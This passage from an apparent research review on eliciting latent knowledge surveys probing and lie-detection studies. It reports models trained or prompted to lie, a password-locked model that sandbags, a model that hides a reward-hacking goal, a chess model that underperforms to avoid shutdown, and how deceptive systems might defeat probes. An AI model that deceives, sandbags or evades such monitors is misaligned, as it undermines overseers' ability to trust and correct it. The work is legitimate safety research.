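| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rates both texts as true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Certain and wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that a probe that gets every answer backwards also has a perfect loss. Training can sort the answers into two groups, but it can't determine which group is "true". Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, though they also described a way to choose without labels in principle.

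*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, common sense, and yes/no questions about a passage. Excluding one model that had already trained on nine of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made both answers equally common, and a probe trained on labelled answers reached 83.7%. CCS was 12.7 points more accurate than the adjusted answers on T5 but about two points less accurate on RoBERTa.

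A second test is more relevant to ELK. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of each prompt to try to make the models imitate the mistakes. The prefix did little harm to most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the activations held information that the model's answers didn't reveal. But a prefix of correct answers affected models in much the same way, so they may just have been reacting to unfamiliar text. CCS also stayed accurate only on activations from the part of UnifiedQA that reads the input. On activations from the part that writes the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

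The answers used for scoring came from ordinary datasets that people can label. A human simulator would probably have done well on them, because a person who has read a film review usually knows whether the reviewer liked the film. It would also have had a low loss, because someone who believes that cats are mammals also rejects the opposite claim. The probabilities that person gives the two claims add up to one, as the true values do.

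Burns and colleagues describe ARC's ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem, which they don't claim to have solved, and their own problem as an empirical one on which current models allow progress. They didn't test models that actively lie, and they warn that CCS can work only if the model is evaluating whether its input is true.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

The loss has zero-loss solutions that have nothing to do with truth or with anybody's beliefs. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this with a short construction. Take any yes/no feature of a question and write h for its value, which is 1 or 0. For instance, h could be 1 when the question contains an even number of letters. Now suppose the probe outputs

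p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the first term of the loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero too. The probe therefore has a perfect loss, and its answer to every question is h.

This shows that bad probes with optimal loss exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them, or even that a linear probe could express them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, so they ran experiments to see what training finds. In the first, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the words were added. The researchers trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points, and a substantial number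 of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

Random words are unlikely to appear at the end of a real review, so the researchers next tested a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copied, and gave her opinion of each review, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. On a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

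In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She was right about everything except companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Her answer to the final question did not appear in the prompt. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would have given about companies, but still did well on the other topics. The simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer.

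In the Alice experiments, a probe that should have reported a fact reported somebody's opinion of it, which resembles the worry about human simulators. The model evidently had the information, since a probe trained on labels worked well in all the experiments. This comes close to meeting ARC's conditions for a counterexample to CCS. However, Farquhar and colleagues caution that when Alice's opinion appears in the prompt, the probe may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one she used. That would still be a failure, but it could happen without the model representing Alice's beliefs.

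They also compared prompt wordings that an experimenter might use without intending to distract anyone. On questions about common misconceptions, unsupervised probes did better when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally. Without the answers, an experimenter would have no principled way to choose between the wordings.

### Models that answer differently for Bob

Neither of these papers studied models trained to give wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created 96 such "quirky" models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of twelve datasets. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so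 for 31 + 48 he rejects 79 and accepts 89.

They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using only prompts with Bob. To do well, a probe had to stay accurate on harder questions while the model was giving wrong answers.

They measured the results with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A probe that guesses gets 0.5, a perfect probe gets 1, and a perfect probe with its answers reversed gets 0.

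The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts reached 0.87, and one trained to reproduce Bob's labels reached 0.53. The researchers report how much of that gap the probe recovered:

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

The reported figure is 75%, calculated from unrounded figures. It was 89% when the questions didn't get harder. These percentages are shares of the gap between two other probes, not of questions answered correctly. The measure becomes erratic when that gap is small. On a dataset about capital cities, where the upper and lower figures were 0.93 and 0.89, the best method scored −103%.

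Mallen and colleagues found that the middle layers of the models tended to represent the correct answer whichever name was in the prompt. In later layers, the probes sometimes matched the model's output instead. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer, measured on the kind of data it was trained on. When they replaced a single prompt format with a mixture of ten or more on one model, Mistral 7B, the methods recovered an average of 41% of the gap, down from 63%.

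CCS did worse than most of the methods that used labels. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. This undermines the main reason for using it, since a method that needs no labels should be able to learn from questions nobody can label. The researchers also used Alice's labels to decide which of its two groups was "true".

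In these experiments, the model knew the answers to the extent that fine-tuning had taught it to give them for Alice. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap, so the information was still there when the model answered wrongly. A probe that copied Bob, who plays a fallible evaluator, would have done badly, but one that predicted Alice's answers would have scored perfectly, because Alice is always right. The owner of the SmartVault has no always-correct evaluator to ask about the hidden theft.

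### A truth probe that scored almost zero

Mallen and colleagues noticed that a probe trained on Alice's prompts might learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model will give, because the two are the same in those prompts. *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a preprint by Jayabahu (2026), isolates this ambiguity in a simple game. The model's instructions contain a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1, and someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

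| | Ally, bit is 1 | Ally, bit is 0 | Rival, bit is 1 | Rival, bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an experimenter trains two probes on conversations with allies, one to detect the true bit and the other to detect the prescribed answer. The labels are identical, so the probes are the same. In conversations with rivals, the true bit and the prescribed answer are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for the true bit is a, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − a.

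Jayabahu trained a copy of Google's Gemma-2-9B with rewards for playing the game well, until it lied to rivals in every test. A probe trained on ally conversations and tested on rivals had an AUROC for the truth of 0.006 at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. This probe had learned to read the prescribed answer almost perfectly, so its low score did not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. Jayabahu found the same contrast in five setups, across three model families, where reward-trained models lied to rivals almost every time.

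The comparison favours the second probe, which had labelled examples from rivals and about twice as many examples in total. The truth may also have been unusually easy to find, since the prompt states the bit and the model might keep a copy of it. When models had to infer the bit, none lied reliably enough for the same test. The ambiguity doesn't always lead to the wrong reading. In two other models, which learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth.

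Another result is closer to ARC's problem. Jayabahu told a Llama model to deceive rivals, using many versions of the instructions, and compared two probes on one version. Both probes classified new ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. An experimenter who could check only the ally conversations would have had no reason to prefer the better probe. Training on some labelled rival conversations solves the problem in the game, but the equivalent in the SmartVault would require correctly labelled hidden thefts, which the owner doesn't have.

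The first probe is not a human simulator in ARC's sense, because the prescribed answer isn't a person's belief. The experiment still shows, on a real network, that two reporters can agree on every case an experimenter can check and disagree almost completely on the rest.

### Harder tests for unsupervised methods

The datasets that make unsupervised methods look good may be unusually easy. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that these datasets often have three helpful properties: truth is the most prominent feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has a definite answer that the model can give. They built datasets without these properties and tested prompting methods, CCS and other probes on them. One probe was trained only on easy labelled comparisons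 between numbers, in the hope that it would generalise to harder questions.

The tests for the first challenge used school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. One of the two solutions, chosen at random, had a distracting feature, such as extra exclamation marks or a character in the prompt who agreed with it. Other tests used political statements that could be sorted by either factual accuracy or political leaning, depending on the prompt. Most methods sorted them by leaning even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

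The second challenge used training sets in which all or almost all the examples were of one kind. In one case, 99% or 100% of the computer commands were safe, and the method had to learn to recognise malicious ones. The third mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should have made confident predictions about the mathematics and uncertain ones about the opinions.

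No method reliably did well on any of these challenges. The researchers also tried combining several unsupervised predictors, hoping that at least one would track the truth. This is a small version of Christiano and colleagues' plan to train many different reporters. Combining predictors sometimes helped, as did combining unsupervised methods with training on easy questions, but neither fully made up for the loss in performance.

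Canavan and colleagues used known answers to give the unsupervised probes more help than they would have in practice. They chose the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems, and decided which end of a probe's output meant "true" by taking whichever gave the higher AUROC. A human simulator could have passed the mathematics test, since people can check school mathematics, but a probe that reported the views of a character in the prompt would have failed it.

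### Getting a model to admit what it knows

Besides probing, researchers can look for knowledge that a model doesn't report by trying to make the model more honest. Wang and colleagues mostly took this approach in their 2025 tests at Anthropic. They ruled out labelled examples from the test settings, because developers most need honesty where they can't check the answers, but allowed unrelated examples, such as conversations in which a model confesses to harmful instructions.

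The five settings needed different evidence that the model knew better:

- **Harm pressure.** Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered a multiple-choice question correctly when someone asked it neutrally and wrongly when the user seemed to intend harm.
- **Password lock.** The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems well only if the prompt contained a password.
- **Secret constraint.** They trained a model to follow instructions written in a cipher and then deny that it had received any.
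- **Hidden goal.** They used a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that rewards it, and to conceal this.
- **Role pressure.** The prompt gave Claude a role that encouraged lying, such as a campaign worker, about a fact it stated correctly elsewhere.

Fine-tuning on honest responses to prompts that encourage deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Wang and colleagues measured honesty differently across the settings they averaged. For the mathematics and multiple-choice questions, a model counted as honest if its accuracy was within 20 percentage points of its accuracy without pressure. In the other three settings, another Claude model judged the responses, with access to facts such as the decoded instructions.

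The cipher setting is the closest to the hidden theft. An overseer who can't read the cipher sees only a polite denial and would probably believe it, so a reporter that imitated this overseer would wrongly call the model honest. The best method got honest answers around 80% of the time or more here. But the researchers had chosen the cipher, which shifts each letter by 19 places, and the hidden instructions were ordinary English. The model had to reveal something it could already put into words, and no one had to translate unfamiliar concepts.

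The password setting is less clear because the model may believe its wrong answers when the password is missing. As evidence against this, the researchers had the model write the user's next message. These messages pointed out an error in 77% of the wrong solutions, but also in 40% of the correct ones.

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies. Simply asking the model whether a quoted transcript contained falsehoods gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and their best technique raised this to 0.88. The models lied when asked directly but often revealed the lie when asked in another context, an inconsistency that a human simulator wouldn't show.

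Linear truth probes did less well. An earlier group had trained a probe on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and reported an AUROC of 0.964 on role-playing conversations. The closest equivalent on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 0.696, or 0.816 when it used only the last token (roughly the last word or part of a word). The probes also generalised poorly to the model with a hidden goal, so the researchers dropped them, though they say more work might have improved them. They did find one internal feature in Haiku 3.5, apparently for correct multiple-choice answers, that detected every lie under harm pressure.

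### Lie detectors that learned the setting

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on lies that models had actually told. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. They asked each model a question neutrally to find out what it believed, then asked again under pressure. In one setting, they told a chess model that it would be shut down if its rating rose above 1,200, and the model then chose a weaker move.

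Fine-tuning Gemma-3 models to detect lies in transcripts raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in their training data. On other types it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. A detector trained to detect false claims of inability in one task transferred to the chess setting, which also involves pretending to be less capable. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play, and more varied training data didn't help.

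The 0.95 measures agreement with labels that another model, GPT-5, had checked using background information about each case. That check changed about 25% of the original labels. The researchers compared GPT-5's verdicts with a person's on up to ten cases per category. The two agreed on every sampled sycophancy case but only 60% of the game-playing ones. A detector that predicted GPT-5's verdicts, as the human simulator predicts a person's, would have scored perfectly even where those verdicts were wrong.

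Hopkins and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure, and each makes it less clear that the model knew it was lying. First, the model may have no access to the real cause of its answer. For example, it may choose an option because of a star printed next to it, then give a plausible reason without knowing that the star mattered. In that case, ARC's breaker couldn't claim that the model had failed to report something it knew. Second, some apparent lies may be automatic reactions to a cue. Third, playing a role may temporarily change what the model believes.

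In some cases, model size helped more than fine-tuning. With simple prompts, the much larger Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning.

### Why every test used answers someone could check

All these experiments needed correct answers for scoring. Sometimes people had labelled a dataset. In the ally and rival game, a program chose the bit, and in the cipher setting, the researchers knew the key. Mallen and colleagues explain that experiments on questions human experts can't answer aren't practical, because there would be no correct answers to measure progress against.

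They relate their work to "sandwiching", in which a method learns only from people who know less than the model, and researchers then score it against experts who know more. This can reveal whether the method copies the less knowledgeable group's mistakes, but only on questions the experts can answer. Canavan and colleagues also scored their methods with known answers, which they say would not be available for real tasks beyond human ability.

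## How far a positive probing result should change belief

Suppose an experimenter trains a probe on a language model and tests it on 200 questions whose answers she knows. It gets 180 right. She could offer this result in support of three different claims:

- **The local claim:** the probe works on this model.
- **The practical claim:** probes of this kind will stay honest on stronger systems, including on questions that nobody can check.
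- **The worst-case claim:** some training strategy has no plausible counterexample.

The result is strong evidence for the local claim. If she drew the questions at random from a larger set, the probe's accuracy on the whole set is probably between 86% and 94%. She should still check how she decided which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used the test answers to decide this for CCS. Under that rule, a probe that guesses at random can't score below 50% and would average about 53% on 200 questions. This bias matters little for a score of 90% but a good deal for one of 55%.

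A positive probing result is almost no evidence for the worst-case claim. The strategy of training a probe on checkable questions already has a counterexample, and successes in other cases don't remove it. Some other strategy might have no counterexample, but today's probes would score about as well on today's models whether or not such a strategy exists. At most, the score might support an assumption about how networks represent facts, which a builder could use.

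Most of the argument about probing is therefore about the practical claim.

### The practical claim in numbers

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the experimenter gives the practical claim a probability of 40% before the test. Let s be the chance of a success if the claim is true and f the chance of a success if it is false. After a success, her belief should be

0.4 · s / (0.4 · s + 0.6 · f)

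Take s = 90% and f = 60%. In 100 imagined cases, the claim is true in 40, and 36 of those produce a success. It is false in 60, and 36 of those produce a success as well. Half of the successes come from cases where the claim is true, so her belief rises from 40% to 50%. Other values of f give very different answers:

| Chance of success if the claim is true | Chance of success if it is false | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
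|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 20% | 75% | 8% |

In the middle row, a human simulator would answer the test questions as well as a direct translator, so passing the test should not change her belief at all. In the bottom row, a reporter that copied people would usually fail the test, perhaps because the people who supplied the labels made mistakes that she knows about. Another thousand questions of the same kind would give her a more precise figure for the local claim, but they wouldn't lower f.

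In the top row, a failure lowers her belief by 26 percentage points, while a success raises it by only 10, because she already expected a success with 72% probability. Her belief after the experiment is still 40% on average, since 0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 14.3% ≈ 40%.

Her expectations also limit how much a success can do. Since s can't exceed 100%,

P(claim | success) ≤ P(claim) / P(success)

Someone who thought a success was 50% likely can at most double their belief in the claim, while someone who thought it 95% likely can multiply theirs by at most about 1.05. genericmodel made this point informally in *genericmodel's Shortform* about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chat models on people's ratings. The writer saw its continued success as only slightly good news, having expected it to work for quite a while. Another participant replied that there was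 further evidence in how consistently AI systems keep to a pleasant persona and how little strange generalisation people have seen. So an observer who predicted a success can still learn from its details.

Repetition helps if the tests are independent. In the top row, five independent successes would raise her belief from 40% to about 84%. But five probing papers that all use questions people can check may all miss the same failure. If a reporter that passes one of those tests would pass them all, the other four add no evidence and her belief should stay near 50%.

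### What Christiano expected from the translation experiment

Christiano's translation experiment trains a model on grammar and definitions and tests it on tone, to try to create a test that a bluffing model would fail. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* also suggests splitting the data by language, for example training a model to answer questions about German and Spanish text and testing it on French.

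Christiano guessed that training on two categories alone would not carry over to a third. He thought success much more likely if the supervisors also trained for plausible or coherent answers, and he put the chance of a strong positive result at "maybe ~50%". Part of his hope came from a talk in which the AI researcher John Schulman suggested that generalisation may be more likely when it amounts to filling in a missing cell in a grid, which here is honesty about tone.

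He also described what people should conclude from each outcome:

| Outcome | What should change |
|---|---|
| The model answers honestly about tone | Pessimists should eventually "lighten up", and researchers would have quantities to monitor for early signs of trouble |
| The model bluffs convincingly | The most optimistic views about alignment face a real challenge, and some machine learning researchers would probably be persuaded |
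| The model fails in more ordinary ways | Researchers have "mundane" problems that they can study on existing models |

If existing models generalised well, Christiano would conclude that the main remaining reason for pessimism about generalisation was that later systems might learn to tell people what they want to hear. That success would be evidence against ordinary generalisation failures but little evidence about the later problem, because GPT-3 would probably generalise well whether or not its successors learned to please their evaluators.

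Some optimists may respond to a failure by predicting that future models, just by being smarter, will generalise honestly from a few categories even though current models don't. Christiano was sceptical of this prediction because the experiment covers only subjects that the model already understands, so a failure would not come from a lack of knowledge that more training would supply.

His main worry about a success was that honest answers resemble the model's training text, a resemblance that would disappear for subjects no person understands. This worry raises f in the illustrative numbers, so a success should change belief less. He still saw some value in the experiment, because translation seemed different enough from the training text that a success would surprise him, and researchers could move to other subjects afterwards.

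He was less concerned that grammar and tone might be a poor stand-in for the distinction between questions people can and can't answer. Researchers could learn what generalisation depends on, then ask whether that distinction is a special case. They could also test the model on technical translations that most bilingual people don't know.

*GENIES* (2023) comes fairly close to this experiment on a larger scale. It tested language models on 69 distribution shifts, where the test data differs systematically from the training data. Most of the shifts used datasets that ChatGPT had helped to write. Reward models, which score the quality of answers, did not generalise honesty or instruction-following to new kinds of data by default. They favoured answers from personas that resemble internet text. That fits Christiano's worry that the original training text influences generalisation, though here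 it pulled models away from honesty. The result is evidence against honesty generalising without help, but it is weaker evidence about probes, which read a model's activations instead of fine-tuning it to judge answers.

### The exchange about plausible answers

The commenter who feared that plausibility training would only hide the problem disagreed with Christiano and put the chance of a negative result above 80%.

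The commenter distinguished two kinds of optimism. Optimists about generalisation expect a model trained on easy questions to stay honest on hard ones. Optimists about scalable oversight expect AI assistants to help people check almost everything, for example by summarising the arguments on both sides or breaking a question into smaller ones. A failed experiment would count against optimism about generalisation but not optimism about oversight. Christiano agreed. He usually relied on oversight himself but thought it inadequate in some cases.

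Christiano and the commenter disagreed about which ways of answering questions would remain after training for plausibility. Christiano pictured all the ways a model could answer as points in an enormous space. Each plausibility check removes many of them, until only a few isolated points remain, one of which is honesty. The question is then whether telling the truth is the easiest way to pass every check. The commenter didn't think the remaining points would be isolated, because a model could fit the training data while being completely honest, coherent but often wrong, or anything in between.

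Christiano answered that staying coherent under close questioning takes a lot of work, because a model has to understand what the words mean to people. He thought honesty would become much more plausible if supervisors kept adding checks until the answers looked coherent however anyone investigated them. The commenter pointed to cases where rewarding plausible answers had produced plausible errors. Christiano replied that nobody had yet tried seriously to make the method work, for instance by asking several questions about one text and comparing the answers.

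The two also used different standards for a positive result. The commenter imagined honesty generalisation on a scale from 0 to 1 and expected translation to score higher than other tasks, but not exactly 1. For an approach that works at any scale, Christiano required an answer that "reflects everything the system knows". A model that answered 95% of questions about tone honestly would fail Christiano's threshold, but it could still give a developer good reason to expect mostly honest reports from the next model. Experimenters therefore need to agree on a threshold before anyone can say how far the result should change their beliefs.

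### The case from unsupervised methods

Collin Burns set out the optimistic case in a companion essay to his CCS paper. He imagines a much stronger successor to GPT-3, called GPT-n, that predicts news articles from their publication dates. If it predicts future articles very well, it must have a better model of the world than any person. Training it to say what evaluators believe would either limit it to claims they can assess or reward it for false ones. Burns suspects researchers may need to use the structure that trained networks happen to have.

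He then asks why a result on GPT-3 should be evidence about GPT-n. In his view, the biggest difference is that people can supervise GPT-3 but not GPT-n. A method that depends on human feedback could therefore succeed on GPT-3 and fail on GPT-n. An unsupervised method works the same way whether or not people can answer the question, so its success on questions they can answer may be meaningful evidence about those they can't.

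Burns gives three reasons for expecting such a method to find the truth:

1. Networks learn features that help them predict. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so a model should benefit from working out whether a text is true.
2. Learned features often have a simple form, such as a direction in the activations. In well-known work on word representations, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen".
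3. Truth obeys logic. CCS relies on this, and few other features behave the same way.

In his account, CCS did not show that current models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, that researchers can separate a model's beliefs from what a person would say, or that future models will represent facts in a simple way when people don't know those facts. The practical claim therefore depends on further predictions.

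One prediction is that GPT-n will represent whether a statement is true, even when no person knows. Suppose someone gives it a list of extremely hard questions with correct answers, then a new question of the same kind. A good predictor should continue with another correct answer if it can. To do so, it would have to represent that the text is truthful. Burns adds that getting a model to think about whether a statement is true seems much easier than getting it to say whether it is.

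Another prediction is that only a few features will look like truth. The model might represent what is actually true, what a person would say, and perhaps what a misaligned AI system would say. Researchers could find all of them by running something like CCS repeatedly and requiring each new feature to differ from the earlier ones. Burns expected that picking the right one would then take only one to three bits of information, and thought even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

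To distinguish the model's belief from a person's, he would use questions that only a superhuman model can answer. The feature for human opinion should stay near 50% on them, while the feature for the model's belief should be confident. This could help with the hidden theft, because the owner could identify the human feature on other questions and then ignore it when it gives a high probability that the diamond is safe. A breaker could respond by proposing a third feature, such as the opinion of a better-informed person, that is confident on most of those questions but still wrong about the theft.

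Burns estimated a probability of about 75% to 80% that GPT-n will represent truth in this way, or that developers can easily modify it to do so.

### How simple and how many

In a reply, Christiano agreed with more of this than his worst-case research might suggest. The core hypothesis is that reporting the truth is simpler for a model than working out which answer will minimise the training loss. He thought this was more likely than not to be right, at least for some time past human level, and called testing it a key priority. The ways it could fail seemed "kind of crazy" to him, and he described his focus on them as a subtle choice of method.

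He doubted that the absence of labels was the main advantage. If a model represents truth along a single direction, an honest reporter is far simpler than any of the dishonest reporters that ARC describes, and supervised training with a penalty for complexity should find it too. Unsupervised methods need the same assumption. He thought the important question was how simply models represent truth, and he saw no clear reason why a model that understands things people don't would represent claims in human language simply. He wanted tests on systems such as Go programs, which have not learned from many true sentences.

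He was also more cautious about the CCS results. He wasn't surprised that a model's activations contain a feature close to its output, so he saw matching the model's own answers as weak evidence. CCS would have to beat those answers, and he judged that it closed about half of the accuracy gap between them and a probe trained on labels. On the averages that exclude one model, the share is about 40%, or 24% when measured from the adjusted answers. Even these shares are hard to interpret, because a probe may learn from labels what the task is as well as which activations track the truth.

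Another commenter disputed the prediction that only a few features will look like truth. Suppose a model represents each of d facts by its own coordinate, set to 1 if the text affirms the fact and −1 if the text denies it. A probe can weight each coordinate by 1 or −1. Every such probe gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, so it satisfies the consistency condition. There are 2ᵈ such probes, and only one calls every true statement true. Picking it out takes d bits, so with 300 facts it takes 300 bits, far more than Burns expected.

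The commenter thought this arrangement unlikely in a real network. But a network might group facts, for example into things that members of one political party believe, and a probe could combine the groups in many ways. Someone else objected that a network can't hold exponentially many features, because their number can't grow faster than the number of parameters. That objection applies to features that a network computes separately, but the commenter was using the word for every direction that CCS could mistake for truth. The commenter also allowed that researchers might save the plan by supplying thousands of bits.

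The value of f for an unsupervised probe depends largely on how this disagreement is resolved. A probe that passes a consistency test has a fair chance of tracking the model's belief if only a few features pass, but if an enormous number do, the result mostly shows that the datasets made truth easy to find.

A further objection was that a method relying on incidental properties of a network probably won't withstand optimisation, either because developers train against the probe's outputs or because the model learns to manipulate its own activations. Burns agreed that the method would not be robust in its current form, but he still thought it could provide a superhuman system that answers questions honestly, which would be useful for finding a better solution. His practical claim is therefore weaker than what the SmartVault requires, because the vault's planner searches through many plans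 for one that the reporter approves.

Later readers thought that many people had changed their beliefs too much in response to CCS. One reviewer had expected CCS to fail, was pleasantly surprised when it worked, and became more willing to try simple methods. But the reviewer came to think that the paired "yes" and "no" texts explained most of its performance, and that CCS in its original form was not especially promising. Another reader said that people had "dramatically overrated the empirical results" because they misunderstood what the researchers had done and why it worked. In the illustrative numbers, those people had used too low a value of f.

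### The case from findings that lasted

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the CCS paper, first argued for caution. His *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022) drew on a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson to argue that an increase in quantity can produce new and unexpected behaviour. In a follow-up, he gave a broader reason for optimism, arguing that experimental findings often survive such changes, provided that researchers think about which generalisation is right and what might break it.

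He gives three examples from deep learning. In 2013, researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network. Networks have since changed a great deal, but he knows of none that escapes the problem, and the main partial remedy has stayed the same. From about 2016, researchers found that networks trained on large amounts of unlabelled data needed fewer labelled examples, and this trend continued until models could learn a task from a handful. The third example is more of a prediction. On a scale from 0, where networks behave randomly in unfamiliar situations, to 10, where they behave exactly as their designers intended, he puts them at about 8. He assumes that their training data is reasonably diverse and that they are highly accurate on familiar data, around 97% for a yes/no task.

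He means that networks' mistakes in new situations will come from a small set of reasonable ones, not that networks will usually be right. A network trained on American street signs might ignore the words on a French sign or replace them with those on a similar American sign, but it probably wouldn't do something completely arbitrary.

Deep learning is young, so Steinhardt also turns to biology. In the last century a group of biologists chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, and some colleagues doubted that anything so simple could teach much about complex organisms. Their work led to restriction enzymes, which became the basis of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod later studied *E. coli* to work out how genes regulate one another, and most of the essential findings also hold in humans.

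Steinhardt's conclusion bears on the two reporters. He thinks "fool people" and "do what they want" both belong to a fairly small set of natural ways for a network to generalise from its training, so it should take little extra information to choose between them. He accepts that this information can't come from judging the network's outputs, but he sees a good chance of getting it from better tools for examining its internals. A probing success therefore matters to him partly as a sign that such tools can work.

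Some of the examples support him better than others. Adversarial examples are a flaw, and their persistence doesn't suggest that a safety method will persist. The finding about labelled data is more relevant because it describes something that kept working as models grew. The biological examples also benefit from common ancestry, as he acknowledges. One reader pointed out that the biologists already knew a lot about people. An alien who had studied only *E. coli* might conclude that intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two and perceive the world mainly through chemicals.

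Steinhardt agrees that a deceptive system much smarter than people could change its internal representations to defeat measurement. He thinks researchers who had built such a system would be in serious trouble whatever method they used, so he wants them to use experiments to steer training away from producing one.

### More recent versions

The case for unsupervised methods has since become stronger. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns, introduced an algorithm for drawing out a pretrained language model's skills without labels. The algorithm was competitive with training on human labels at recognising common misconceptions, checking mathematical solutions and judging helpfulness. The researchers also used it to train a chat assistant from the base version of Anthropic's Haiku 3.5, and the assistant beat a similar one trained with human supervision.

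This is good evidence for the local claim on useful tasks, and it weakens the suspicion that unsupervised methods work only as demonstrations. It is weaker evidence for the practical claim, because people can check misconceptions, school mathematics and the helpfulness of a reply, so a model that had learned to reproduce human judgement could also do well. Canavan and colleagues ran tests in which truth was not the most prominent feature. Those tests are harder to pass by accident, and no method was reliable on them.

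Researchers at Anthropic suggested that a good lie detector could help train a model to be more honest, and that an honest version of a model could help oversee the original during training. They said the first use depends on whether the detector is robust enough to train against safely, which brings back the objection about optimisation. A high score on a fixed set of lies doesn't show that it is, because the model that told those lies had not been trained to avoid the detector.

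A developer can also test the practical claim in steps. She trains a model on physics problems of difficulty 1, where she can grade the answers, and tests it at difficulty 2, where she can grade them with more effort. If honesty carries over, she has some evidence that it will also carry over to difficulty 3, where she can't grade the answers. Repeating this with each new model gives her evidence about short jumps, which are easier to justify than one long extrapolation to a superhuman system.

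This doesn't work if the model deliberately behaves well wherever it expects a check, because such a model will pass at difficulty 2 whatever it plans to do at difficulty 3. For that kind of failure, a success is about equally likely whether the practical claim is true or false, so belief should stay at 40%.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* tries to deal with this condition first. It separates safe inputs from dangerous ones, where disobedience could do great harm, and argues that the rest of the problem becomes much easier if developers can rule out that the model is working to hide its likely behaviour. Moving to dangerous inputs might still introduce something new that breaks the model's tendency to follow instructions, but developers could study similar transitions among safe inputs without the model trying to interfere with the results. How far such experiments could take them, even with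 tools for examining the model's internals, is still an open question.

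## Why theorists and experimenters count progress differently

Two people can agree on what a probing experiment found and still disagree on whether it was progress on ELK, because they define progress differently.

### Two standards

By ARC's standard, a researcher makes progress if she finds a strategy that survives attempts to find a counterexample, a sharper counterexample, or a reason the problem is hard. A counterexample is sharper if it defeats more strategies or needs fewer pessimistic assumptions. At the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues weren't sure that ELK had any fundamental difficulty, as opposed to a series of technical ones. They thought that if it did, a counterexample that cleanly captured the difficulty would be major progress in itself.

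Experimenters look for a method that measurably recovers knowledge from real models. For example, one method that uses no labels might close half the accuracy gap between a model's own answers and a probe trained on correct labels, and a later method might close 60%. Experimenters would count that as progress, even though nobody can say whether either method would work on the hidden theft.

Under ARC's standard, a strategy fails if even one counterexample on the list defeats it. Suppose someone improves a strategy so that it yields an honest reporter in 95% of training runs instead of 60%. An experimenter would call this a large advance, but the strategy still fails under ARC's rules. ARC can also make progress by adding a counterexample to its list, even though this doesn't make any model work better.

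### Three results, judged twice

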